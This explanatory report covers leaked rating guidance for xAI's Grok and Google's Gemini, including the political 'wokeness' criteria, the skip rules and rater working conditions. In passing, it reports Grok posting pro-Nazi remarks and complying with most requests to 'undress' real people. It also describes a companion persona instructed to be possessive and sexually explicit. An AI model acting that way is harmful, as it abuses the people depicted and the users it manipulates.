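# Reported rating guidance for xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini, 2024–2025

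## How human raters shape a chatbot

Companies that build chatbots pay people, called raters, to judge the chatbots' answers. Raters follow written instructions, known as rating guidance, which contain rules, scales and worked examples for scoring answers. Developers seldom publish this guidance, and raters often sign agreements not to share it.

In 2024 and 2025, reporters obtained parts of the guidance for Google's Gemini and for Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI builds and runs inside his social network X. xAI wanted its staff to look out for "woke ideology" and political bias, and Google wanted its contractors to stop skipping questions on subjects they did not know. The reports drew attention because outsiders otherwise have to use a chatbot's answers to guess how its developer wants it to behave. Those answers are a poor guide, since a slanted reply may be either what the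 developer asked for or a training failure the developer would like to fix.

A language model first learns from a huge body of text. Developers then shape its manner and judgments in a stage called post-training, and most rating work either feeds into this stage or checks its results. Snoswell, a researcher in AI accountability at Queensland University of Technology, wrote *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* in July 2025, after Grok had posted pro-Nazi remarks on X. He lists four places where a company can put its values into the product: the choice of text for the first stage, feedback on answers, standing instructions for the finished chatbot, and filters that block certain requests or replies. For the feedback step, he says, the developer writes a detailed manual of its preferred stances, and human reviewers or other AI systems use it to grade the chatbot's answers.

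### One task, from start to finish

A rater sees a prompt with one answer or, often, two. Suppose the prompt asks whether a person on blood thinners can take ibuprofen, and the rater sees two answers. The first is short, warns of bleeding and suggests calling the pharmacist. The second is longer, warmer and better organized, and says occasional use is harmless.

The rater reads both answers and compares them using the guidance, which defines "better" for this task. The rater may score accuracy, tone and layout separately, or choose one answer and perhaps mark how much better it is. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* includes a statement in which Google listed style and format, alongside content, among the things its raters comment on. A rater with no medical knowledge can therefore still do part of this job properly, such as seeing that the second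 answer is easier to read. But that rater may not be able to tell whether the answer is dangerous, and will pick the wrong one if they go by its pleasant manner.

A skip rule sets out which tasks a rater may or must leave unrated. The usual reasons for skipping are that half the text is missing, or that the material is harmful and the rater has not signed a consent form for it. Lack of expertise can be another reason, but Google reportedly withdrew it for Gemini in December 2024. Raters who go ahead without the expertise may be able to add a note saying they don't know the subject, though this helps only if a person or program later takes the note into account.

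Vendors also often give each task an estimated average time, within which the worker is supposed to finish. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 American data workers and 15 longer interviews. More than half of the respondents with such time limits thought they were often too short to do the task accurately, and 87 percent of all respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they had no adequate training. The union has an interest in such findings, and because the survey covered data workers in general, its percentages can't be read as figures for Gemini's raters. Still, they make it unlikely that every rater considers every line of the guidance on every task.

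Google's raters score answers, rewrite them and test the systems, according to Goreja, who relayed a Wired report in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Dr. Harbin, a rater who worked on Gemini through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic, told The Christian Science Monitor that the work was like marking a paper that a high-school student had plagiarized from the internet. xAI calls its raters tutors, a title it also gives to the people who label its data. In *AI Tutor* (2026), a job advertisement from September 2026, the company asks tutors in the humanities to check answers for factual errors, bad reasoning and "ideological slant", and to write model answers. It also asks them to help engineers design the scoring rubrics, so some tutors help shape the guidance as well as follow it.

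Once a rater submits a score, the developer combines it with others, because one person's opinion of one answer is unreliable. Raters disagree, get tired and make mistakes. The developer may average several scores for the same answer, or look for patterns in comparisons across thousands of prompts.

### Training and measuring

A developer can do two things with the pooled scores.

A company can train its chatbot on raters' judgments. In the standard method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers first train a second program, the reward model, on the raters' choices to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer. The chatbot then answers many new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Engineers use a reward model because no workforce could read every answer that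 a chatbot produces in training. Through the reward model, a rater's judgment about ibuprofen can also affect answers about other drugs, and perhaps about other kinds of risk, that no rater ever looked at.

In this setup, an instruction in the guidance affects the chatbot only to the extent that raters apply it. If hundreds of raters consistently mark down answers that lecture the user, the reward model can learn the pattern. If they overlook the instruction or interpret it differently from one another, it has little effect. Tutors can also influence the chatbot by writing good answers for it to imitate.

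The other use of ratings is to measure how well a model performs. Raters score answers to the same prompts from last month's version and this month's, and the developer compares the averages. People at the company use the results to decide whether the new version is ready for release and what to fix if it isn't, but the scores aren't used to train the model. Google described its own ratings this way to Engadget, saying that in aggregate they help the company see how well its systems are working.

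A developer could use the same score to train a chatbot or to measure its performance, and the rater's task may look the same in either case. The guidance is still of interest if the developer only measures, because the company chose the standard it grades its chatbot by.

### Three texts that can state what a developer wants

Rating guidance is one of three places where a developer writes down how its model should answer. The other two have different readers.

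The guidance goes to raters and to the managers and trainers above them. Raters have to apply it while working through a queue of tasks, so it tends to consist of examples, such as an answer that is too preachy and one that is acceptable. The public sees it when a current or former worker shows it to a reporter.

A system prompt is text containing standing instructions that the company places before the user's message each time the chatbot runs. Users normally don't see it. Engineers can rewrite it in an afternoon, without retraining the model. Fortune (2025) quotes a cofounder of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI, on how quickly such a change can alter a chatbot's behavior. He was discussing a July 2025 revision in which xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Two months earlier, the company had added a milder warning against automatically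 deferring to mainstream authority and media. Outsiders could follow these edits because xAI publishes Grok's system prompts. Snoswell noted that July that the company was changing them daily.

A model specification is a document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, in which a developer states how its model should behave. If the developer publishes it, users can read it to decide whether to trust the product, and researchers can check the model against it. A specification is usually more general than rating guidance, and it has no effect on the model until someone uses it in training or testing, for example by turning its principles into guidance for raters.

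Different teams may write the three texts at different times, although ideally the specification would come first and the other two would follow from it. A company can also have detailed rating guidance with no public specification. A reporter who obtains a rating document may therefore have found the working version of a public policy or a policy that appears nowhere else, and has to compare the texts to know which.

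### The tutors at xAI and the contractors at Google

xAI employed its tutors directly. It had more than 900 of them in February 2025 and about 1,500 by September, when they made up the largest team in the company. The figures don't quite agree with one another. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* has about 700 people joining since February, which would put the starting number nearer 800. Perhaps the counts come from different weeks. On either figure the team grew by more than half in seven months.

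On Thursday, September 11, xAI asked its tutors to take a series of tests on coding, finance, medicine and other subjects, due the next morning. More than 200 completed them. On Friday evening the company dismissed at least 500 tutors by email, a third of the team, saying it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". Generalists did a variety of tasks, from annotating videos to writing assignments. The dismissed tutors lost access to xAI's systems at once, though the company promised to pay them until their contracts ended or until November 30. These details come from Business Insider, which saw the messages. The other accounts, including Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025), repeat its reporting. xAI did not dispute the story when Reuters asked for comment. According to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*, the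 company pointed to a post on X in which it promised to make its team of specialist tutors ten times larger.

The change affects how long the leaked guidance can be taken to represent the company's practice. The documents date from early 2025, when the workforce was made up largely of generalists, or at least included hundreds of them. By September 2026 xAI, now advertising under the name SpaceXSI, preferred humanities tutors with a doctorate or equivalent scholarship. It offered Americans $35 to $75 an hour and was willing to take tutors on as contractors, no longer only as direct employees.

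Google outsourced the rating to vendors. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that workers at Appen and Accenture rated the answers of Bard, Google's chatbot before Gemini, some for as little as $14 an hour. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese group Hitachi, later supplied many of the people who rated Gemini.

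Gemini's raters are harder to count than xAI's. Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*, reported the union's figure of around 1,800 GlobalLogic employees who rated, labeled and trained for Google's AI products, including products other than Gemini. Futurism, summarizing a Guardian article, reported that thousands of American raters earned $16 to $21 an hour. Goreja reported that Google's vendors dismissed more than 200 of these contractors during 2025, most of them at GlobalLogic. By comparison, xAI was listing tutor jobs at $45 to $100 an hour in September 2025, according to Entrepreneur.

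A Google spokesperson told Eidelson that the raters "are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet," Google's parent company. The spokesperson was responding to a union complaint to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces workers' right to organize. The union alleged that GlobalLogic had forbidden talk about wages on its internal forums and had fired Ricardo Levario, who led a team of "super-raters", for starting such conversations. In earlier cases about contract staff on Google Help and YouTube Music, the board had ruled that Alphabet had enough control over the workers to count as their employer. Alphabet was fighting those rulings in court.

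Using a vendor makes it harder to infer a company's intentions from a leaked rule. xAI's tutors got their instructions from the company that trains the model. Gemini raters got theirs through GlobalLogic, so the wording might be Google's or a GlobalLogic manager's version of what Google wanted, and the reporter has to establish which.

### The reports by date

- **December 2024:** TechCrunch, whose story Engadget relayed, reported that Google had told GlobalLogic to stop raters skipping prompts outside their expertise.
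- **February 2025:** Business Insider published xAI's instructions to tutors on "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", a report that the newsletter Musk Watch later recalled.
- **September 2025:** The Guardian described the work of GlobalLogic's raters, and Business Insider (2025) reported that xAI workers were reviewing explicit material from Grok.
- **February 2026:** The Washington Post reported that xAI had asked staff to sign a waiver about sexual and disturbing content, as recounted by Dodds, in *Inside Grok’s pivot to porn*, and Knobloch, in *Media report*.

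## What xAI told the tutors who rated Grok

Most of what outsiders know about xAI's rating guidance comes from one Business Insider article from February 2025. The reporter saw internal documents and used accounts from seven current and former employees. Five of them said new tutors had to review an onboarding document in which xAI explained how Grok should answer. xAI did not reply to Business Insider.

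A reporter saw the document's text rather than relying on workers' memories of it, and five people called it required reading. This is good evidence that the document was real and in use, but weaker evidence of how strictly tutors applied it.

Snoswell and Musk Watch later described the document in passing, and Rumage's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* gives one of its examples. *Grok AI*, from the Substack newsletter The Pratt Perspective, condenses Business Insider's article into a few bullet points. All four rely on Business Insider, so they don't independently confirm its reporting.

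### The onboarding document

xAI set out ten principles for Grok's answers and gave tutors a definition of "wokeness". The word "woke" began as slang for being alert to racial injustice, and its critics now use it for progressive views on race, gender and related subjects that they consider dogmatic. "Cancel culture", the other thing tutors had to look out for, is a critical name for shunning or punishing people over views that others find offensive.

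Both terms are hard to use as scoring criteria. Two tutors can read the same answer about school curricula and disagree about whether it is woke. A definition reduces the disagreement somewhat, and worked examples probably reduce it more, because a tutor can compare the answer with one the company has already judged.

According to Snoswell, the document also said more generally that xAI did not want Grok to "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias". It told tutors that Grok should avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not.

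A tutor can follow both instructions, but only after making a judgment. If a user asks Grok to agree that immigrants commit most of the crime in a city, a tutor following the warning about imposing opinions would mark down both a reply that cheers the user on and one that scolds the user for asking. To follow the warning about false balance, the tutor also has to know what the crime figures show, or at least have a view, before deciding whether a reply that treats both positions as reasonable is fair or evasive. The tutor can look up the answer to a factual question, but a moral or political question may have no answer to look up, so the tutor has to rely on personal judgment or infer an answer from the company's examples.

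xAI also told tutors that Grok should avoid certain subjects unless the user raised them. The Pratt Perspective lists racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism among these, under the heading "social phobias". The newsletter is a condensed retelling, so its gist is more reliable than its exact wording. As described, the rule would still let Grok fully answer a question about the history of antisemitism in France, but not add an aside about racism in the stands to a summary of a football match.

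This instruction is easier to apply than the warning about false balance because a tutor can usually tell from the prompt whether the user raised the subject. Some cases are borderline. If a user asks why a neighborhood's population changed in the 1960s, an answer that leaves out racism might be wrong.

The document also named legal matters that tutors should flag. Flagging generally brings a problem to someone else's attention, whereas a low score only counts against the answer.

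### The graded examples

The best-known example is the question of whether it is possible to be racist against white people. xAI wanted the answer to be "a hard yes", according to The Pratt Perspective.

People who disagree about this question often disagree about what the word means. In everyday use, racism is prejudice or hostility toward people because of their race, and by that definition the answer is plainly yes. Some scholars and activists reserve the word for prejudice backed by social power, and by their definition white people in the United States are generally not its targets. A chatbot could explain both usages and let the user choose. An instruction to give a hard yes favors the everyday definition, and a tutor who followed it would presumably mark down a reply that opened with the competing definitions. Tutors would learn from it that Grok should answer directly, at least on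 this question, and that hedging is a fault.

In another example, Grok answered that Disney's diversity quota could help support "meaningful representation". Rumage reports that xAI employees flagged the answer as a violation of the chatbot's principles.

A tutor could read this verdict narrowly, to mean that Grok should describe what a quota is for and what people say about it without endorsing it. A tutor could also read it broadly, to mean that favorable remarks about diversity programs should lower an answer's rating. The Pratt Perspective describes the guidance in the broad way, as flagging "pro-diversity responses". The difference would matter in training, because a reward model could learn to favor neutral answers if tutors marked down every endorsement on either side of a contested policy, but could learn a political preference if they marked down only praise for diversity.

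It is debatable whether the two verdicts fit the rule against imposing opinions, but they set different standards. Under one, Grok should take a firm position on a contested question, while under the other it is faulted for a mildly favorable remark.

Other examples in the document dealt with the border crisis, nuclear war, misgendering (referring to someone as a gender they do not identify with) and the one-drop rule, the old American doctrine that a single Black ancestor made a person Black. Most of the reported examples therefore concern race, gender or immigration, subjects on which American conservatives had accused chatbots of leaning left. The full set may have been more varied, because a reporter writing about a long document naturally picks out its most striking passages.

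One worker told Business Insider that the general idea seemed to be to train "the MAGA version of ChatGPT", a reference to Donald Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again". This impression does not establish what xAI intended. But tutors who shared it might have scored accordingly, even on subjects the written examples did not cover, because people who are unsure how to apply an instruction tend to guess what their boss wants.

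### Projects on political answers and images

The onboarding document gave new tutors general guidance. xAI also ran separate projects on particular kinds of answer, including one in late 2024 on "political neutrality". Business Insider learned of that project from two people, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the onboarding document.

The timing fits what xAI was saying about Grok. According to Musk Watch, xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin said in December 2024 that the company was struggling to filter biased ChatGPT responses out of Grok's training data, and that these responses were the main reason Grok still gave biased answers. This difficulty gave xAI an obvious reason to have tutors work on the political answers too.

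xAI also told its reviewers to challenge Grok's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics, according to Rumage, who again cites Business Insider. "Challenge" could cover quite different tasks. A tutor might write a follow-up message arguing with Grok, to see whether it defended its answer or gave way, or might simply mark down an answer that accepted a progressive claim too readily. In either case the choice of topics affects the result. Tutors who go looking for unsupported claims in answers about socialism will find some, but they won't find the unsupported claims in answers about free markets unless somebody also asks them to look there.

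The guidance covered images as well as text. Business Insider described an image project called Aurora, which used political examples. Aurora is also the name of the image generator xAI added to Grok in December 2024.

### Sexual material

xAI's instructions on sexual material changed during 2025, and in this case the skip rule itself was part of how the company shaped the model. The main account is a Washington Post investigation of February 2026 by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, along with people familiar with Musk's thinking, and obtained internal documents. Neither Musk nor xAI responded to their detailed request for comment.

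Three people told the Post that xAI had at first advised workers on several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material, so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it. Two people said this had changed by summer 2025. One of them, who worked on Grok's image generator, said xAI had told staff that it was fine to label AI-generated nude images of people. Another employee, who worked on audio recognition, said the team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations, and sometimes on depictions of sexual violence.

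Developers need labeled nude images both to build filters that detect nudity and to build generators that produce it, so permission to label them does not by itself show that xAI wanted Grok to make them. The audio work is clearer evidence of intent. Siddiqui and colleagues report that the team received lewd conversations while working to train Grok to take part in such exchanges. A manager said some of the recordings came from people talking to the chatbot in their Teslas.

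The person on the image team also said that users had often asked Grok to "undress" someone since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. That estimate is based on one worker's view of the requests that happened to come up, and it doesn't show whether anyone had instructed tutors to reward compliance.

xAI had begun preparing its staff before the summer. A few weeks before Musk left his government post in May 2025, the company asked members of its human data team, which oversees the tutors, to sign a waiver. Signing it meant accepting exposure to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content", which xAI warned could be traumatizing. The Post obtained a copy, and two former employees confirmed that they had received it. Soon after Musk's return to the company, a human resources note told the team to ask job candidates whether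 they would be comfortable working with explicit material.

The waiver alone is weak evidence that xAI wanted Grok to generate disturbing material, because people who moderate content or test safety filters also have to look at such material, and an employer may ask for their consent. Some xAI employees nevertheless took the waiver as a sign that the company was now willing to produce whatever would attract and keep users, and later events gave that view some support. Within weeks of Musk's return, xAI released Ani, an animated companion. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained Ani's standing instructions from the source code of Grok's website and verified them. xAI told the chatbot to behave as a jealous, possessive partner who was always somewhat aroused and willing to be sexually explicit. These instructions are more direct evidence of xAI's intentions than the waiver or the hiring question.

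Two of the Post's sources also gave a motive, saying that in meetings Musk was promoting a new measure, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to the chatbot.

The more permissive rule made the tutors' job harder because they now had to tell explicit but lawful material from illegal material, which xAI instructed them to flag. Business Insider (2025) reported in September that some workers had encountered AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children. According to Tangermann's *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*, Business Insider had spoken to twelve current and former workers who regularly came across explicit content in their jobs. Fallon McNulty of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organization that collects reports of such material, said a model that permits nudity is "much more nuanced than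 a model that has hard rules". She added that its developer has to take very strong measures to keep out anything involving children.

One former worker told Business Insider they quit because there was so much upsetting material. Departures like this, together with the new hiring question, may have changed who was rating Grok. People who stay in such a job, or accept it after being warned, are likely to be more comfortable with explicit content than those who leave, and may judge different answers acceptable.

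## What Google told the contractors who rated Gemini

xAI had at first told workers to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it. Google's skip rule was about what raters knew. In December 2024 the company stopped letting the people who rated Gemini pass over prompts on subjects outside their expertise.

TechCrunch reported the change on December 18 after seeing internal guidance and correspondence. GlobalLogic had announced the change to its contractors the week before and said it came from Google, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*. TechCrunch quoted a few sentences of the guidelines and other outlets repeated them, but no outlet printed the rest.

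### The old rule and the new one

The old rule for contractors who lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" for a prompt was "please skip this task". Engadget described skipping as optional, though the wording reads more like a polite order. In practice, contractors had some choice because each had to decide what expertise was critical. Someone with a year of college statistics might skip a question about clinical trials or might feel able to rate it.

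The new wording was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Google now wanted contractors to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they did not know the field.

Contractors could still skip a task for two reasons. The first was missing material. Techzine gives the example of a task without its full prompt or response, while Engadget says more generally that a big chunk must be missing. The second was harmful content that raters could evaluate only after signing a special consent form. Google had therefore stopped accepting lack of knowledge as a reason, including for subjects such as medicine and law. No outlet reported what happened to contractors who kept skipping tasks.

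One contractor objected in the internal correspondence that they had thought the point of skipping was "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". This assumes GlobalLogic sent skipped tasks to people who knew more. It may have, but none of the reports explains where skipped tasks went. If a task simply went to the next person in the queue, it would have moved along until it reached someone who knew the subject or mistakenly believed they did.

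No outlet printed Google's reason for the change. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) suggested that it looked like an effort to process more data at a lower standard. This is a reasonable guess, because the vendor has to reassign every skipped task or leave it unrated.

### A medical question under each rule

Techzine illustrates the change with a niche cardiology question. Suppose, for example, that a contractor who used to teach high-school English has to rate Gemini's answer to a person with long QT syndrome, an inherited heart rhythm disorder, who asks whether it is safe to take clarithromycin, a common antibiotic. Gemini replies in three tidy paragraphs that the normal dose is fine. This is wrong, because the drug can make the rhythm problem worse and doctors generally avoid it in such patients.

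Under the old rule, the rater sees that the question is medical and skips it, and the system logs at most that she skipped. If GlobalLogic then gives the task to a former nurse, Google gets one informed, low rating. If nobody qualified ever sees it, Google learns nothing about the answer, not even that it was easy to read.

Under the new rule, the rater has to go ahead with the rating. She can tell that the answer is clear and well organized, and gives it good marks for that. She should leave its accuracy unrated and write the note. It isn't known whether the rating form let her leave that part blank. If it required a number there, or asked for one overall score, she would have to guess.

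Under the new rule, a rater who doesn't know the subject leaves scores and a note, where the old rule would have left a gap. A gap is easy to spot in a table of results, but only the note distinguishes these scores from an expert's. The new rule would be fairly harmless, and even useful, if Google used the notes to discard these raters' accuracy scores and keep their layout scores, but no outlet reported whether it did.

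### Google's reply

Google had not answered TechCrunch when Techzine wrote its account. Google later sent a statement, which Android Authority attributes to spokesperson Shira McNamara. Engadget received the same statement with one sentence worded differently.

Google said that raters do many kinds of work across many of its products, and that they comment on style, format and other factors as well as content. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but in aggregate are "a helpful data point" for measuring how well its systems work. This leaves open whether the ratings affect the algorithms indirectly, through what Google does with those measurements.

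A spokesperson also told Engadget that the new language need not affect Gemini's accuracy, because Google was asking raters to score only the parts they understood, such as the formatting. The spokesperson mentioned FACTS Grounding, a benchmark Google had released that week, which tests whether a model's answers are accurate "with respect to given inputs" and detailed enough to be satisfactory. Such a test can catch a model that misreports a document in its prompt, but it would catch the clarithromycin mistake only if the prompt included a text about the drug's risks.

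The reply doesn't answer the contractor's objection. The new rule does no harm if the English teacher rates the layout and someone with medical training rates the rest, but Google did not say that anyone else would do so.

Google's response helps settle whether the rule was Google's or GlobalLogic's. Google explained what it was asking raters to do and did not dispute the quotations. It also did not refer reporters to GlobalLogic, though it does so when they ask about pay.

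### The Bard guidelines of 2023

Even before December 2024, Google's raters were judging unfamiliar subjects. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) drew on accounts from six current contract workers and on documents that workers shared with Bloomberg. Bloomberg also put the raters' instructions online, so readers could check the quotations against the text, which they can't do with the 2024 rule.

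The workers said they assessed answers on anything from medication doses to state laws despite having no specific expertise. Google gave them a six-point scheme for judging whether an answer was helpful, with criteria including how specific, fresh and coherent it was. They also had to check that it contained nothing harmful, offensive or misleading. Under the guidelines, they could rely on their "current knowledge or quick web search" for that last check and did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check".

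In one worked example, the question was "Who is Michael Jackson?" and the sample answer dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. Google told raters that this was wrong but minor in the context of the question. This is a sensible way to weigh errors, since the film's date matters little to someone who wants to know who Jackson was, but raters have to know a subject to tell which errors are minor. Alex Hanna, a former Google AI ethicist, objected to the leniency itself, telling Bloomberg that such errors make these tools more likely to look as if they are giving correct details when they are not.

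Another example concerned the evidence a rater could use to determine the right dosage of Lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Popular Science instead described it as a request to judge whether Bard's dosage advice was helpful and true. In both accounts, Google expected people without medical training to handle a question about doses. A quick search will turn up the usual starting dose, but a rater may not have time to learn how to judge an answer about a patient with failing kidneys, who may need less. Alba reported that deadlines for some audits were as short as three minutes.

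Other tasks required closer checking. Popular Science described one in which workers received a user's question, Bard's response, and several AI-generated sentences with their sources. Google warned them that the sentences would often misrepresent the source or add information that was not in it. Comparing a sentence with its source takes patience but less outside knowledge, although a lay reader may still not understand a technical source.

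Raters needed no expertise to spot some failures. One rater saw an answer, which may have come from Bard, to a request for the best words that could be made from the letters k, e, g, a, o, g and w. It listed 43 suggestions. The first was "wagon", which needs an n, and the other 42 were all "WOKE".

Google's search raters had similar complaints when the company moved some of them to rating chatbot answers. They had between 60 seconds and several minutes per task, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*. One described the problem to Insider as "Three hours of research to complete a 60-second task".

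Google's defense in 2023 was much the same as in 2024. It told Bloomberg that workers who worried about accuracy might have been rating tone or presentation, and that ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models". It also said it used a sliding scale to get more precise feedback "to improve these models". According to Search Engine Land, Google has employed search raters since at least 2005 and has long said, similarly, that they do not directly affect rankings, though it may use their feedback to evaluate changes.

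It is unclear what changed between the two sets of guidelines, because no outlet reported when the "critical expertise" sentence first appeared. Google may have tightened its practice after 2023 and then loosened it again, or the vendors that rated Bard may always have had different rules from GlobalLogic. The December 2024 rule is more cautious in one respect, since it required GlobalLogic's contractors to rate only what they understood and to admit what they did not, whereas the Bard guidelines let a rater judge a whole answer after a quick search.

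In 2023 Google also told Bloomberg that its suppliers determined the workers' "hours and tasks assigned". That is hard to reconcile with a company spokesperson's explanation in December 2024 of which tasks contractors should no longer skip.

### The work at GlobalLogic

*Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), citing Wired's reporting, says that Google started building a team of "super raters" in 2023. GlobalLogic eventually hired as many as 2,000 of them, all with advanced degrees, including writers and teachers. The contractors who received the new skip rule were therefore often highly educated, though a degree in one field is little help in rating answers about another.

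The Christian Science Monitor's June 2024 article *These English PhDs helped train Google's AI bot* gives the fullest account of the job before the change. It relies on written testimony from workers and on what half a dozen former GlobalLogic workers remembered in interviews, and it does not print any guidance. Many of those interviewed were unhappy about their pay. GlobalLogic's executives did not respond to an interview request.

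Hayes Hightower Cooper, a former English teaching assistant, told the Monitor about a question on the weaknesses of different petri dishes for growing black mold. He scored answers on grammar, clarity and sensitivity, among other things. He could judge the grammar and clarity of the mold answer without knowing any biology, which is roughly what Google later told all contractors to do. Another prompt asked whether Rohit Sharma or Virat Kohli, both Indian cricketers, was the better player. Gemini picked Sharma based on batting averages, then Kohli based on matches won. A rater has to decide which measure counts, and expertise in cricket would only partly help.

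Cooper also handled questions such as "Are straight people okay?", which needed a separate "trust and safety" reading to check that the reply was appropriate. When raters disagreed over the wording of an answer on a sensitive subject, other people made the final decision. Allison Harbin, quoted in the same article, said these people were not ethicists. She also alleged that Reddit comments and YouTube videos counted as valid sources while she was there. If she is right, a contractor looking up an unfamiliar subject could have relied on an anonymous post without breaking the guidance.

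One worker, in testimony that seven others cosigned, described a workload of close to a thousand tasks a day. Mariangela Mihai, an anthropologist, said that she and a team of four completed 12,000 in four days. If four people split that evenly over eight-hour days, each had less than 40 seconds per task, which is too little time to check a medical claim, with or without a skip rule. Many of these tasks may have been very short, or the workers may only have been sorting them; the Monitor doesn't say.

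GlobalLogic's workers knew little about the purpose of their work. The firm told them to keep their work on Gemini secret, and one said it had told them not to put Google on their résumés. Raters in 2025 still faced rapidly changing guidelines, Futurism reported from the Guardian's interviews, and one said of the work that they "had no idea where it was going" or how Google used it. Not knowing this affects how a contractor can apply the new rule. A rater who thinks the score might be used to teach Gemini medicine has more reason to hold back from rating a medical answer than one who believes Google only wants comments on layout.

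Some contractors helped write the instructions. Ricardo Levario, a former elementary-school teacher and one of the first 25 super raters at the vendor GlobalLogic, often graded and rewrote answers or drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). Instructions in GlobalLogic's documents could therefore have come from its raters as well as from Google's engineers.

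Fraizer also reports that Rachael Sawyer, who helped train Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent material, received a waiver acknowledging that the work could harm her mental health. She declined to sign it. GlobalLogic seems not to have pursued the matter, and her working conditions stayed the same. The waiver may not have been the consent form mentioned in the skip rule. If it was, at least one rater who withheld consent kept doing the work, and the exception protected people less than its wording suggests.

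### Comparing Gemini with Claude

Later in December 2024, TechCrunch published a second story about GlobalLogic's work on Gemini. It reported that contractors were comparing Gemini's answers with those of Claude, a rival model made by Anthropic. TechCrunch again relied on internal correspondence and again did not publish the full instructions.

For each prompt, the contractors saw an answer from each model and had up to 30 minutes to decide which was better. That is ten times the shortest Bard deadline, and long enough to look up a drug interaction properly. The criteria included truthfulness. Techzine's *Google uses Anthropic's Claude to improve Gemini AI* and The Decoder also list comprehensiveness, but Digital Watch's *Google tests Gemini AI against Anthropic's Claude* lists verbosity instead. The difference matters because a rater might reward a long answer for covering everything or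 mark it down for rambling. It may come from translation, since Techzine's quotations from the skip rule also differ slightly from Engadget's. Without the scoring sheet, an outsider can't tell whether Google wanted longer or shorter answers from Gemini.

The contractors identified the rival model as Claude from references to it on Google's internal comparison platform. At least one answer identified its source as Claude, created by Anthropic. Bard's raters had seen a similar clue in 2023, when an answer opened with "As of my knowledge cutoff in September 2021", a phrase people associated with OpenAI's GPT-4. Google told Bloomberg at the time that it had not trained Bard on data from ChatGPT. Raters who recognize a model may let their opinion of its maker affect their ratings, so a company that wants a fair result would normally hide the names.

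In an internal chat, contractors remarked that Claude was stricter about safety than Gemini. Claude refused one prompt outright. A contractor considered one of Gemini's responses a serious safety breach because it included nudity and bondage. These remarks show that at least some raters counted a refusal in Claude's favor, but not how Google had told raters to score refusals or whether a model would lose marks for refusing too readily.

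McNamara confirmed that Google DeepMind, the division responsible for Gemini, sometimes compares Gemini's output with other models' output, which she called standard industry practice. She said it was inaccurate to suggest that Google had used Anthropic's models to train Gemini. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products or train competing models without its approval. Google, a major investor in Anthropic, would not confirm whether it had permission to use Claude in the tests.

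## Three readings of the reported guidance

People disagree about what these documents are evidence of. Some see rating guidance as the working version of a specification, so the public can learn from a leak what the developer wants from its model. Others see ordinary quality control, or in xAI's case an attempt to correct a bias the model already had. The raters' accounts support a third view, that the guidance mostly reflects how companies organize and pay for the work.

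### The guidance as a working specification

Snoswell believes that a company that trains a chatbot on its manual of preferred stances is "effectively coding these values into the machine". He thinks all developers do this, and sees a cautious corporate outlook in Microsoft's Copilot and a concern with safety in Anthropic's Claude. He thinks Grok differs because Musk's many public statements let outsiders trace the chatbot's answers to his opinions. Snoswell also compares Grok with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into posting hate speech in 2016, but he thinks Grok's behavior came at least partly from its design.

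Whether he is right about a particular company depends on what it wants from its raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possibilities. Designers may want raters to stand in for them, judging as they would in the many cases they have no time to look at. They may want independent evidence, either about facts or about what the public finds acceptable. Or they may give raters some authority over the model because the raters represent the wider population. The guidance works as a specification if raters are standing in for the designers, but much less so if the company wants to learn from the raters.

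Coyne quotes the OpenAI researchers who trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as saying "we are aligning to our preferences". They wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant in a 2022 project, and did not screen them for agreement. Outsiders would therefore have learned little about Anthropic's opinions from a leak of that project's instructions.

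xAI's onboarding document looks more like OpenAI's approach. The company defined the fault it wanted tutors to find and gave them examples it had already judged. A tutor who thought the question about racism against white people deserved a longer answer than "a hard yes" was not being asked for a second opinion. It would help to know whether xAI checked tutors' scores against its own verdicts, as OpenAI did, but no outlet has reported that.

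Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Business Insider that xAI was taking a political stance. Some of the tutors agreed, saying the training favored right-wing beliefs. Their impression deserves some weight because they had seen more of the guidance than any outsider. But they too were inferring the company's motives from its examples.

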